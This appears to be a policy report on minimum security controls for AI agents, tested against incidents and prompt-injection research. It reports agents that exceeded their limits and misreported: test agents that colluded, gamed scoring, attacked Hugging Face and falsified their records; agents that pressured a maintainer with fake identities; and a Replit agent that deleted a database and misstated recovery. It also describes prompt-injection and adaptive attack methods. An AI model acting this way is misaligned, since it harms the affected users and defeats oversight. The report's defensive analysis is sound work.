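The rule helps less when the user has a lot of access. An administrator might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains a prompt injection with instructions to delete records. If both the administrator and the agent have the right to delete them, only the limit to the current task would stop the deletion, because summarising a page doesn't require deleting records.

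An inspector can test the limits on an agent's access by attempting forbidden actions from its account and confirming that the system blocks them. It is harder to judge whether the agent needs the access it does have, because a company can describe the agent's task so broadly that almost any access seems justified.

Add-ons for agents need similar limits. FDD cites a finding by the security firm Koi that 824 of about 10,700 add-ons in one online marketplace (nearly 8%) were malicious or unauthorised. This is a reason for a company to allow only add-ons it has checked, though Koi's count doesn't measure how many bad ones the checks would catch.

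The NCSC sets out four levels of network isolation and four of computing isolation. The network levels range from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. The computing levels range from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one with dedicated hardware. A regulator could require a particular level, as Australia does with the Essential Eight.

A simple test is to try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox. If the attempt is blocked, the basic settings work, but a capable agent might still find a way out. NIST tells organisations to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and therefore recommends that both people and AI systems try to break the controls before anyone relies on them. A small business would probably have to pay its supplier or a specialist to do this.

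ASD used to recommend that AI applications flag risky actions, as defined by the organisation, for human approval. Since September it has recommended that they require human approval before "sensitive or high-impact actions". The new wording is firmer but doesn't define those actions. The joint guidance says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Its examples of such actions include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

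An inspector can confirm that an agent can't complete a listed action without approval, but this doesn't show whether the approver pays attention. If an agent sends someone 400 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, reading them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. A fair test would be to plant a few obviously wrong requests and count how many the approver rejects.

**Logs.** An inspector can have an agent perform a known action, look for it in the log, and then use the agent's account to try to change the entry. The joint guidance warns that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and hard to interpret. A company could therefore pass this test without anyone reading the logs, much as Target didn't act on the alerts its software raised.

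NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, and that this may require more than ending the program. They may also have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the AI model. A timed drill can test all of this. If stopping an agent takes five minutes, one that takes two actions a second will take another 600 in that time. The drill should also cover nights and weekends. NCSC suggests running new agents only in office hours at first, when people are around to intervene.

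**Incident reporting.** NIST makes the clearest recommendation to report incidents, but its definition of a "control incident" covers only "uninstructed" actions, and NIST counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. The definition suits research into agents that misbehave on their own. If a regulator copied it into a reporting rule, companies wouldn't have to report an agent that followed instructions on a web page and emailed customer records to a criminal, unless another rule covered the theft.

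This is also the hardest control to verify. An inspector can compare a company's reports with its logs, but can't easily find incidents the company hasn't noticed. Outsiders may notice some of these first. NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' internet traffic easy to trace back to them, and NIST recommends a channel through which outsiders can report problems. An inspector could test that channel by sending a message through it.

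### An illustrative floor

The minimum standard below turns the eight controls into requirements that can be tested in later sections against incidents and the track record of older lists of controls. It is an illustration, and no government, insurer or company has proposed it.

| Control | Minimum requirement | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | The organisation registers every agent, with its owner, purpose, accounts and tools. Unregistered agents get no access. | Mostly, by sampling from other records |
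| 2. Separate identity | Each agent has its own account and uses credentials that expire, wherever the system allows it. | Yes |
| 3. Least privilege | An agent has only the approved tools and data that its task needs, never exceeds the rights of the user it acts for, and can't change its own permissions. | Partly, because need is a matter of judgement |
| 4. Isolation | Each agent runs in a sandbox that blocks all network connections except approved ones. | Mostly, but a test can't rule out every escape |
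| 5. Human approval | A named person approves payments, permanent deletions, changes to access rights and the release of confidential data. | Yes for the block, partly for the quality of approval |
| 6. Logs | The organisation records every tool use and outside request for six months, where the agent can't alter the record. | Yes |
| 7. Means of stopping the agent | Staff can cut off an agent's accounts, network and model within five minutes, and practise doing so twice a year. | Yes, by a timed drill |
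| 8. Incident reporting | The organisation tells a named authority within 72 hours about serious unauthorised actions by an agent, including those caused by prompt injection. | Partly, because some incidents go unnoticed |

The six-month period for keeping logs comes from the EU AI Act, and 72 hours is a common deadline in European reporting rules. The five-minute limit is a placeholder. A regulator might reasonably want a much shorter limit for an agent that trades shares than for one that books meeting rooms.

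The minimum standard leaves out the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, because many organisations already use them for riskier tasks and a rule would need to cover those uses too. A company that met all eight requirements might still use an agent for tasks the agencies advise against. The standard also leaves out patching and MFA for staff, which the existing baselines cover.

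The floor does not require organisations to prevent prompt injection itself. It assumes that some injections will succeed, and relies on least privilege, isolation and human approval to limit the damage. ASD sensibly recommends that agents treat outside content as untrusted, and that organisations prevent such content from overriding instructions or permissions. But FDD cites NCSC's view that it may be impossible to remove the risk completely, because a language model has no clear boundary between instructions and data. An inspector could also try 100 known attacks and learn little about whether an agent would resist a new one.

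## Whether a minimum list would have prevented recent agent incidents

One way to test the illustrative floor is to ask whether it would have prevented past incidents. Four of the six incidents below happened in ordinary use. The other two happened while researchers were testing agents, so a floor for ordinary deployment might not have applied to them.

Each incident gets two verdicts. The first is whether the controls on the minimum list would have prevented it if they had worked properly. The second is whether a rule requiring those controls would have prevented it, assuming the rule applied and an inspector ran the simple tests described earlier. "Likely" means roughly a two-in-three chance or better, "unlikely" means one in three or worse, and "possible" means anything in between.

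### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. No outsider directed them. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring.

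Isolation was the main control that failed, and it would likely have prevented the attack if it had worked. But OpenAI would have thought it already complied with a rule requiring isolation, and a basic test from inside one sandbox might well have found nothing wrong. The agents exchanged messages through an internal service they needed for their work, and they had only the minimal permissions for using it, so in that respect the company already followed least privilege.

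The other controls would have added little. The floor's list of actions that need human approval doesn't include attacking another company. The floor also requires staff to be able to stop an agent within five minutes. They would have had plenty of time, since the main message board appeared on 8 July and the attack began on 11 July, but the floor doesn't require them to monitor the agent. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* mentions alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. A rule requiring the floor would therefore have been unlikely to prevent the break-in.

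METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. Logs that agents can't alter would have made the investigation easier, but would not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI could also have concluded that the minimum list didn't apply, because it believed these agents were confined to a test and could not act on real systems.

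### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

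AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and no agent escaped its sandbox here. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities, and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people.

Limiting the agents to approved connections would likely have prevented most of these actions, as long as the approved sites let them download tools but not publish code or send messages. A rule requiring such a limit might have prevented them, but this is less likely. Many developers download tools from the same sites where they publish code, so an organisation could approve such a site and comply with the rule while its agents could still publish code. AISI could have complied fairly easily, since it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

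Detection was a much bigger problem than the speed of the response. The behaviour had begun three days before the first alert, which came from AISI's general security monitoring because this evaluation had no live monitoring. AISI stopped every run within an hour of that alert, so meeting the floor's five-minute limit would have stopped them at most 55 minutes sooner.

Fixing the task would probably not have been enough to prevent this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task's limits. But AISI found the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. This supports using technical limits, which don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

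AISI advises businesses to require Cyber Essentials throughout their supply chains. That may be good advice in general, but the incident only weakly supports it, because a human reviewer caught the malicious code and Cyber Essentials does not require code review.

### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. No attacker was involved, and the agent could delete the database by mistake because it had direct access to live data.

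Requiring human approval before permanent deletions would likely have prevented this, provided that software enforced the requirement. Lemkin tried to impose the same control through an instruction, but the agent could ignore it. Because Lemkin did recover the data, a company could also argue that the deletion wasn't permanent and so needed no approval under the floor's wording.

It is less clear that a rule would have helped. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Under a minimum standard for deployers, the duty to protect the live database would have fallen on Lemkin, a customer who could not redesign Replit's product. A regulator would also be unlikely to inspect one person's software project. A rule might still have worked indirectly if enough customers had asked Replit for a compliant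 product.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens, the digital keys that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. Google's security researchers reported that the attackers used the tokens over about ten days to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, which store sales records. With the tokens, the attackers didn't have to deceive the chat agent. More than 700 organisations may have been affected.

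The minimum list requires credentials that expire, but this helps only if a stolen token expires before the attacker uses it. An attacker who still has access to the supplier's systems may also be able to steal the new token. Least privilege would have helped more, because a chat agent that books sales meetings rarely needs every customer record, and a narrower token would have exposed less data.

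Okta, a company that sells login software, said attackers tried to use its Drift token and failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved network addresses. The floor does not require this restriction. Its isolation rule limits where an agent can connect, but not where somebody else can use the agent's credentials. Both verdicts are therefore "possible", and the most likely benefit is that the attackers would have stolen less.

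Okta was reporting its own success, and one company's experience is weak evidence. But the Drift incident is better suited to research than most, because hundreds of organisations used the same product and faced the same attackers in the same month. Salesforce could compare losses between customers that gave Drift narrow access and those that gave it broad access. Selection effects would remain, although all of the customers had the same weak point at the same supplier.

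### Binance

The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the largest of the six by far, at about $6.3 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) summarise the company's own report:

- In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that attackers had altered. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's work and colleagues.
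- In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware, which Binance's security software missed.
- On 20 October the attackers used that computer and internal AI tools to reach the computers of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets. On one they found a token that allowed them to deploy software.
- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from the wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, then took others.

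The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it.

Neither Constantin nor EconoTimes explains what the AI tools could do or whether they were agents. If a tool had more access than the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled, least privilege should have blocked the step on 20 October. Blocking that step might not have prevented the theft, because the attackers would probably have looked for another way in. They spent five months on the operation and had already compromised a wallet engineer's computer once without the AI tools.

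Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the other steps were all conventional and that "none of it required a model." One of the steps he lists used a deployment permission that was too broad, but it was on an engineer's computer, so it falls under ordinary access rules rather than a minimum standard for agents. Human approval of agents' payments wouldn't have applied either, because a script made the transfers and bypassed the usual withdrawal process. A minimum standard for agents therefore probably wouldn't have prevented either step, though fuller details about the AI tools could change that.

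### Coldcard

The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software for Coldcard, its device for storing bitcoin. The tools missed a serious flaw in how two components worked together. Attackers later used the flaw to steal more than $100 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor.

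The review tool may not have been an agent, but even if it was, the eight controls would not have prevented the loss. They limit what an agent can do or help people respond after an incident, but none of them checks whether the agent does its job well. It is also hard to say that AI caused the loss, since the flaw was in the product and human reviewers might have missed it too.

### The verdicts together

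| Incident | Setting | Main cause | Control missing or too weak | Prevention if the controls had worked | Prevention if a rule had required them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Testing | Agents | Isolation | Likely | Unlikely |
| AISI, July 2026 | Testing | Agents, after the operator gave them open internet access | Isolation | Likely | Possible |
| Replit, July 2025 | Ordinary use | Agent with direct access to live data | Human approval, least privilege | Likely | Possible |
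| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Ordinary use | Outside attacker | Probably least privilege | Possible | Possible |
| Binance, October 2026 | Ordinary use | Outside attacker | Perhaps least privilege for the AI tools | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Coldcard, 2026 | Ordinary use | Outside attacker, using a flaw that the AI review missed | None of the eight | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Working controls would likely have prevented three of the six incidents, but two of those happened in tests. No incident is rated "likely" in the last column. The reasons differ: OpenAI thought it already had the control, AISI could have met the requirement with a list of approved sites that was too broad, and Replit's customer couldn't change the product.

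The minimum list helps most when an agent causes the harm by itself, and least when an outside attacker uses an AI tool only as a way in or exploits something the tool missed. It also helps least in the two cases with the largest known thefts. An organisation that met the minimum but neglected ordinary security could still lose a lot of money in an incident that newspapers would describe as involving AI.

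### Famous cases and hindsight

These six incidents became famous because they were large, strange or unusually well documented, so they are not a representative sample of what goes wrong with agents. An agent that pays an invoice twice rarely makes the news. Publicity also depends on who notices. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed its break-in in a blog post on 16 July, and OpenAI's disclosure followed. If the agents had harmed only OpenAI, the public might have learned much less.

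A list of well-known incidents also leaves out the cases where controls worked. When an approval step stops an agent from deleting a database, the company has no incident to announce. Such a list may therefore make the minimum list of controls look less effective than it is.

Hindsight, by contrast, can make the list look more effective than it is. The eight controls are broad, and someone who knows how an incident ended can usually find one that was missing, as investigators could with the card merchants. In a fairer test, assessors would review the controls of several similar organisations without knowing which later had an incident. Having two assessors work separately would also show how much the verdicts depend on the assessor.

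The reported facts of an incident can change. In July, Fortune described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. In August, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. Anyone who classified incidents by motive would have had to reclassify this one within weeks, though the conclusion about isolation stays the same. METR's account also has limits, because three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts.

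Working controls would likely have prevented one of the four ordinary incidents, but four is also far too few to estimate a percentage. Even if the four were a random sample, the true share of ordinary incidents that such controls would prevent could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

### Incident databases and the missing number of agents

A larger collection of incidents would help, but the existing ones don't record the information needed to answer this question. The OECD's monitor covers AI in general and uses AI to write its entries and to label each event as an incident or a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm). One entry, OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026), is about a new product that lets agents trade cryptocurrency, though nothing had gone wrong. A count of entries about agents would therefore include product launches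 as well as thefts, and it would rise as companies released more agents even if none of them caused harm.

No public dataset seems to record, for a systematic set of agent incidents, which controls the organisation had and whether they were working. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved in serious incidents, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so investigators could not fully investigate every incident. Investigating a random sample of reported incidents would be more useful for judging a minimum list than fully investigating only the most famous ones.

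AISI's test has something that the other cases lack, which is a known number of attempts. The 10 runs with unsanctioned actions were 8% of the total, but the rate varied widely between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had opened internet access, removed the filters and in some runs accidentally told the agent that no legitimate solution existed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A single bad run could therefore lead to several.

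Nobody publishes the number of agents in ordinary deployment, so nobody can calculate an incident rate for them. If reported incidents doubled in a year, the risk per agent could have halved, because the number of agents quadrupled, or risen by a third, because the number grew by only half.

It isn't even clear what to count. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, but about 700 agents took part in it. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so the share that joined the attack could be 3.5% (if it launched 20,000) or less than 1% (if it launched 90,000). AISI warns that the 19 actions it reports were not 19 separate incidents, since most came from one sustained line of activity.

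Insurers could count the policyholders that use agents and the claims that involve agents, without having to define what counts as one agent. Resilience's figures suggest that insurers have recorded few such claims so far. These losses may still be rare, or insurers may not ask on claims forms whether an agent was involved.

The inventory required by the minimum standard could supply part of the missing number. If every covered organisation had to report how many agents were on its register, how many hours they ran and what they had permission to do, a regulator could compare incident rates for similar agents and check whether those with narrow permissions cause fewer serious incidents than those with broad ones.

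## Which findings carry over to AI agents

Too few agent incidents have been reported to tell whether a list of minimum controls works, so most of the evidence still comes from older lists. The table compares the five main cases.

| Case | Who it binds | How anyone checks | Outcome measured | Reported effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Firms that want certain government contracts or supply some large customers | Reviewed questionnaire, plus an outside test for Plus | Insurance claims | 92% fewer among certified firms | No published counts, and careful firms may be likelier to certify |
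| Cyber insurance | Firms that want cover | The firm's own answers, often tested only after a claim | Claims and notices to the insurer | 31% fewer with MFA for all three purposes, 82% fewer with hardening | Selection effects and wrong answers |
| Essential Eight | About 100 core federal bodies | The bodies' survey answers, with a few audits | Share of bodies at Level 2 in all eight strategies | 19% in 2022, 22% in 2025 | No reliable count of incidents, and stricter requirements from November 2023 |
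| US patching deadlines | Civilian federal agencies | CISA's scans and tools inside agencies' networks | Critical flaws fixed by a one-week deadline | 53.6% at agencies, 34.2% elsewhere | No count of break-ins, and agencies differ from other organisations |
| Payment card standard | Businesses that take cards | Questionnaires, and assessors or scanners that the business pays | Compliance of breached firms | None of nearly 300 fully compliant | Investigators look harder after a breach |

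None of these cases shows both that a rule changed what organisations did and that incidents then fell. The first two count incidents but compare firms that may have differed in other ways. The two government mandates show what organisations did under a rule, but not whether they had fewer break-ins. St James's Place reported both widespread certification and fewer incidents, but had no comparison group. The Israeli survey linked a directive to controls and controls to incidents, but its margin of error is wide enough to include zero effect.

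Across these cases, an organisation's claim to have a control was weak evidence that the control worked. Australian auditors confirmed only about half the claims they tested, and Target passed a full assessment weeks before intruders got in.

The findings conflict on how much basic controls achieve. The Cyber Essentials figure suggests that five simple controls prevent almost all claims. Yet MFA became nearly universal among insured firms without claims falling, and American hospitals with more security technology had more breaches. The insurers and the hospital researchers may have counted questionnaire answers and products rather than working controls. But the basic Cyber Essentials certificate also depends on a questionnaire, so this can't explain why its figure is so much better. Selection probably explains a good part of the difference.

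The results of the two government mandates also seem to conflict. Full compliance in Australia rose by three percentage points, while American agencies fixed about 19 more of every 100 critical flaws on time than other organisations did. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because an Australian body fails if it misses one strategy, whereas an American agency gets credit for each flaw it fixes. The American rule also requires one action by a set date, and CISA can often check from outside whether the agency has acted.

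### Effect sizes and rankings

None of the percentages in the table is a usable estimate for agents. Each depends on how attackers were getting into ordinary companies at the time, and on which companies had the control. Agents also generally can't use MFA, so neither the 31% in the insurers' data nor the 99% for Microsoft accounts applies to them. The nearest substitute is a credential that expires quickly, but no study described here has measured how many incidents such credentials prevent.

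The ranking of controls has the same weakness. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour accept that past studies may be a poor guide when attackers change their methods. Their example is a deepfake that impersonates a company's leaders. None of the controls they reviewed would stop it, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the company's network. The same is true of an attacker who hides instructions in an email to an AI agent.

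A finding is more likely to carry over if we know what caused it and the same cause applies to agents. Patching was the second-best predictor of incidents in the older studies, but that finding does not pass this test for prompt injection.

### Why prompt injection has no patch

Patching works when attackers use a known flaw, the software's maker issues a fix and the organisation installs it. CISA therefore adds a flaw to its catalogue only if there is a clear remedy. Prompt injection would not qualify because it has no clear remedy.

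Programmers did find a remedy for older attacks that resemble prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists several in which attackers supplied data that a computer then treated as a command. In SQL injection, for example, a visitor to a website types part of a database command into a form, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that separating data from commands worked, whereas trying to recognise malicious text did not.

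Unlike a database, a language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives both as one sequence and predicts what comes next, as David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a sentence in it telling the model to approve the application. The developer can label the CV as data or train the model to give such sentences less weight. Both make the attack harder, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore the sentence. A filter for known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the sentence.

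Some flaws in agents can be patched. The harness and the connectors to other systems are ordinary software, and existing baselines already cover them, along with the computer the agent runs on. A developer can also train a new model to resist more prompt injections, which is worthwhile, but some injections will still succeed.

Even a complete fix can take a long time to spread. According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

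### Tests with attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much better than it is, because real attackers change their wording when the first attempt fails. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injection. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for new attacks written for that model.

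That model is now obsolete, but two tests from late 2026 found that adapting the attack still matters a great deal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with up to 64 attempts per task. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents as the attackers.

| Test | Model under attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
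|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | Five other models | 0.6–4% | 79–95% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | 34% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, November 2026 | Six other models | Not tested | 90–99% |

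Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent does one job while attackers try to make it do something unrelated. In one, the agent books a tutoring session, and the attackers hide text in the booking confirmation to make it record blood pressure readings. The unwanted actions are deliberately harmless, so a model can't pass the test merely by recognising danger. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each scenario. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in 87% of the scenarios over the first 150 tries, and in 66% over all 320.

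These conditions favoured the attackers. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside its models, and the attacking agents got a score after every try, whereas an ordinary criminal would learn much less from a failure. In a separate comparison with the safeguards on, an adaptive attack on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. But the scenarios and the attacking model were also different, so the safeguards may not explain the whole improvement.

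Developers report lower figures for some of their products. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and an attacker will not pick scenarios at random. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor.

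A good result in one setting may also be a poor guide to another. In February, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in material that an agent processes. A buyer who saw only the lower figure would underestimate the risk to an agent that reads email.

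None of these figures is an incident rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The researchers call this an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. However, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would expect five successes.

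The results support the illustrative floor's assumption that some injections will succeed, even when a supplier reports a success rate near zero.

### Fewer tools and permissions

An organisation's attack surface was the best predictor of incidents in the older studies, probably because nobody can exploit a service that is switched off. Switching it off works even if the defender doesn't recognise the attack or know about the flaw. Removing a tool from an agent works the same way, since an agent without a payment tool can't make a payment even if someone misleads it.

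In the most direct test, *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked ten defences with injections that an AI model rewrote after seeing which ones worked. Some defences were filters, which try to remove malicious text before the agent reads it. Others limited what the agent could do. On GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. PIGuard, a filter, had stopped every attack that had not been adapted, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded against it. Against Progent, which restricts the agent to the tools and arguments that the user's request calls for, 7.7% succeeded.

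Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately on another small model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one handwritten template, so this is a weak test of what a determined attacker could do. But both studies found effects in the same direction.

Filters for web pages did even worse in some tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks adapted to the defences compromised agents about 92% of the time on average. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against one defence, SnapGuard, from 15.9% to 80.6% on one type of agent. A defence whose built-in examples show an agent refusing to enter passwords did much better on login pages, where attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time. We would expect this if defences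 mainly stop the attacks their designers had in mind.

Limits on actions also reduce the share of ordinary tasks that agents complete. DRIFT, another defence of this kind, lowered that share from 70.2% to 45.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent lowered it by at most seven percentage points. PIGuard and another filter cut task completion by a quarter to a half because they removed text that the agent needed.

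The benefit also depends on how precisely users describe their tasks. Ma and colleagues distinguish requests such as "change my address to 1234 Maple Street" from requests to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. With PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on precise requests and 54.2% on to-do-list requests. An attacker can write the injection as one more item on the list, so it doesn't look like an attack. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of request, partly because it often limited the agent to reading when the user had not named an action, which also kept the agent from doing the job.

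Removing tools also does little to prevent false answers. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 81% of the time when they aimed to change what the agent told the user, and 29% when they aimed to change something in an application. An agent with no payment tool could still give an employee the wrong bank account number, and the employee could then make the payment. In the competition, attackers usually had to both carry out the attack and hide it from the user, and they did so thousands of times. Human approval is therefore much safer if the approver checks the payee and amount in the payment system itself rather than in the agent's summary.

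David C passes on a strict rule for deciding which tools to remove: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would have only the access that the company would give the stranger. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices couldn't pay them. A company that wants an agent to read invoices and pay them has to accept some risk and limit the damage another way.

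### An agent that already has access

Most of the older controls make it harder for an outside intruder to get in. Firewalls block unauthorized connections, MFA stops logins with stolen passwords, and patches close software flaws. An agent that misuses its access has already passed these checks. It has a genuine login, runs on an approved computer, and sends valid instructions to the payment system.

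A misled agent is also harder to notice than an intruder. An intruder may log in from a new country or open files that the account's owner never uses, whereas a misled invoice agent is still doing its normal work of paying invoices, and the only thing wrong is the payee.

AI agents may cause incidents without an attacker. Penligent, a security company, relays examples from Anthropic in which coding agents deleted branches of a code repository, uploaded a login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a live database. The agents were trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted. No malicious text was involved, so better detection of it would not have stopped them. Penligent also reports Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of an agent's requests for permission. Many of those requests may have deserved approval, but users who approve requests that often can easily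 stop reading them.

A limit on what an agent can do caps the damage, whatever the cause. Suppose a company's agent can pay invoices of up to £50,000 and makes 40 bad payments before anyone notices. The loss could reach £2 million. If the company's bank refuses any payment from the agent above £2,000 and stops it after ten payments a day, the company can lose at most £20,000 a day. That maximum is the same whether a criminal hid instructions in an invoice, somebody stole the agent's credentials or the agent misread a decimal point.

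maximum loss = largest payment × payments per day × days until detection

At ten payments a day, the 40 bad payments would take four days and cost at most £80,000, which is 96% less.

The limit also makes the company less dependent on its other defences. Suppose the company has a filter, and an attacker sends 40 fake invoices, each for the largest amount the agent may pay.

| Largest payment | Loss if the filter stops 90% | Loss if the filter stops 10% |
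|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | £200,000 | £1.8 million |
| £2,000 | £8,000 | £72,000 |

An attacker who adapts can move the company from the middle column to the right-hand column without anyone at the company noticing. Even then, the loss with the lower limit and a failed filter is smaller than the loss with the higher limit and a good filter.

The example depends on several conditions:

- The bank or payment system enforces the limits, and the agent can't change them.
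- The limits apply to all the company's agents together. Five agents with separate limits could lose £100,000 a day.
- Somebody checks the payments. If small fake invoices go unnoticed for 100 working days, the loss reaches £2 million again, and small ones may well be harder to spot.

The limits also create work. If the company receives 30 invoices a day and 25 of them are below £2,000, a person has to handle the five large ones and the 15 small ones beyond the daily limit. Letting the agent pay all 25 small invoices would save most of that work but raise the maximum daily loss to £50,000. The company can weigh the work saved against that known maximum.

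Some harms take only one action. A single email can leak the whole customer list, and a single command can delete a database. To limit leaks, a company can cap how many records an agent may read in a day. To protect against deletion, it can require approval for deletions and keep backups that the agent can't reach. Backups are one of the older controls that carry over most directly, because restoring data works the same way whether a criminal deleted it or an agent did so by mistake.

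### Covering every agent

Gaps in MFA matter so much because attackers look for the accounts without it. The same applies to agents whenever an attacker can choose which one to target. For example, an attacker can send the same malicious document to every address in a company and wait for the weakest agent to open it.

According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that succeeded against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. A company that moves its main agents to the best model but leaves an old one running in the accounts department may therefore gain little protection against a skilled attacker. An unregistered agent with a permanent key creates a similar weakness.

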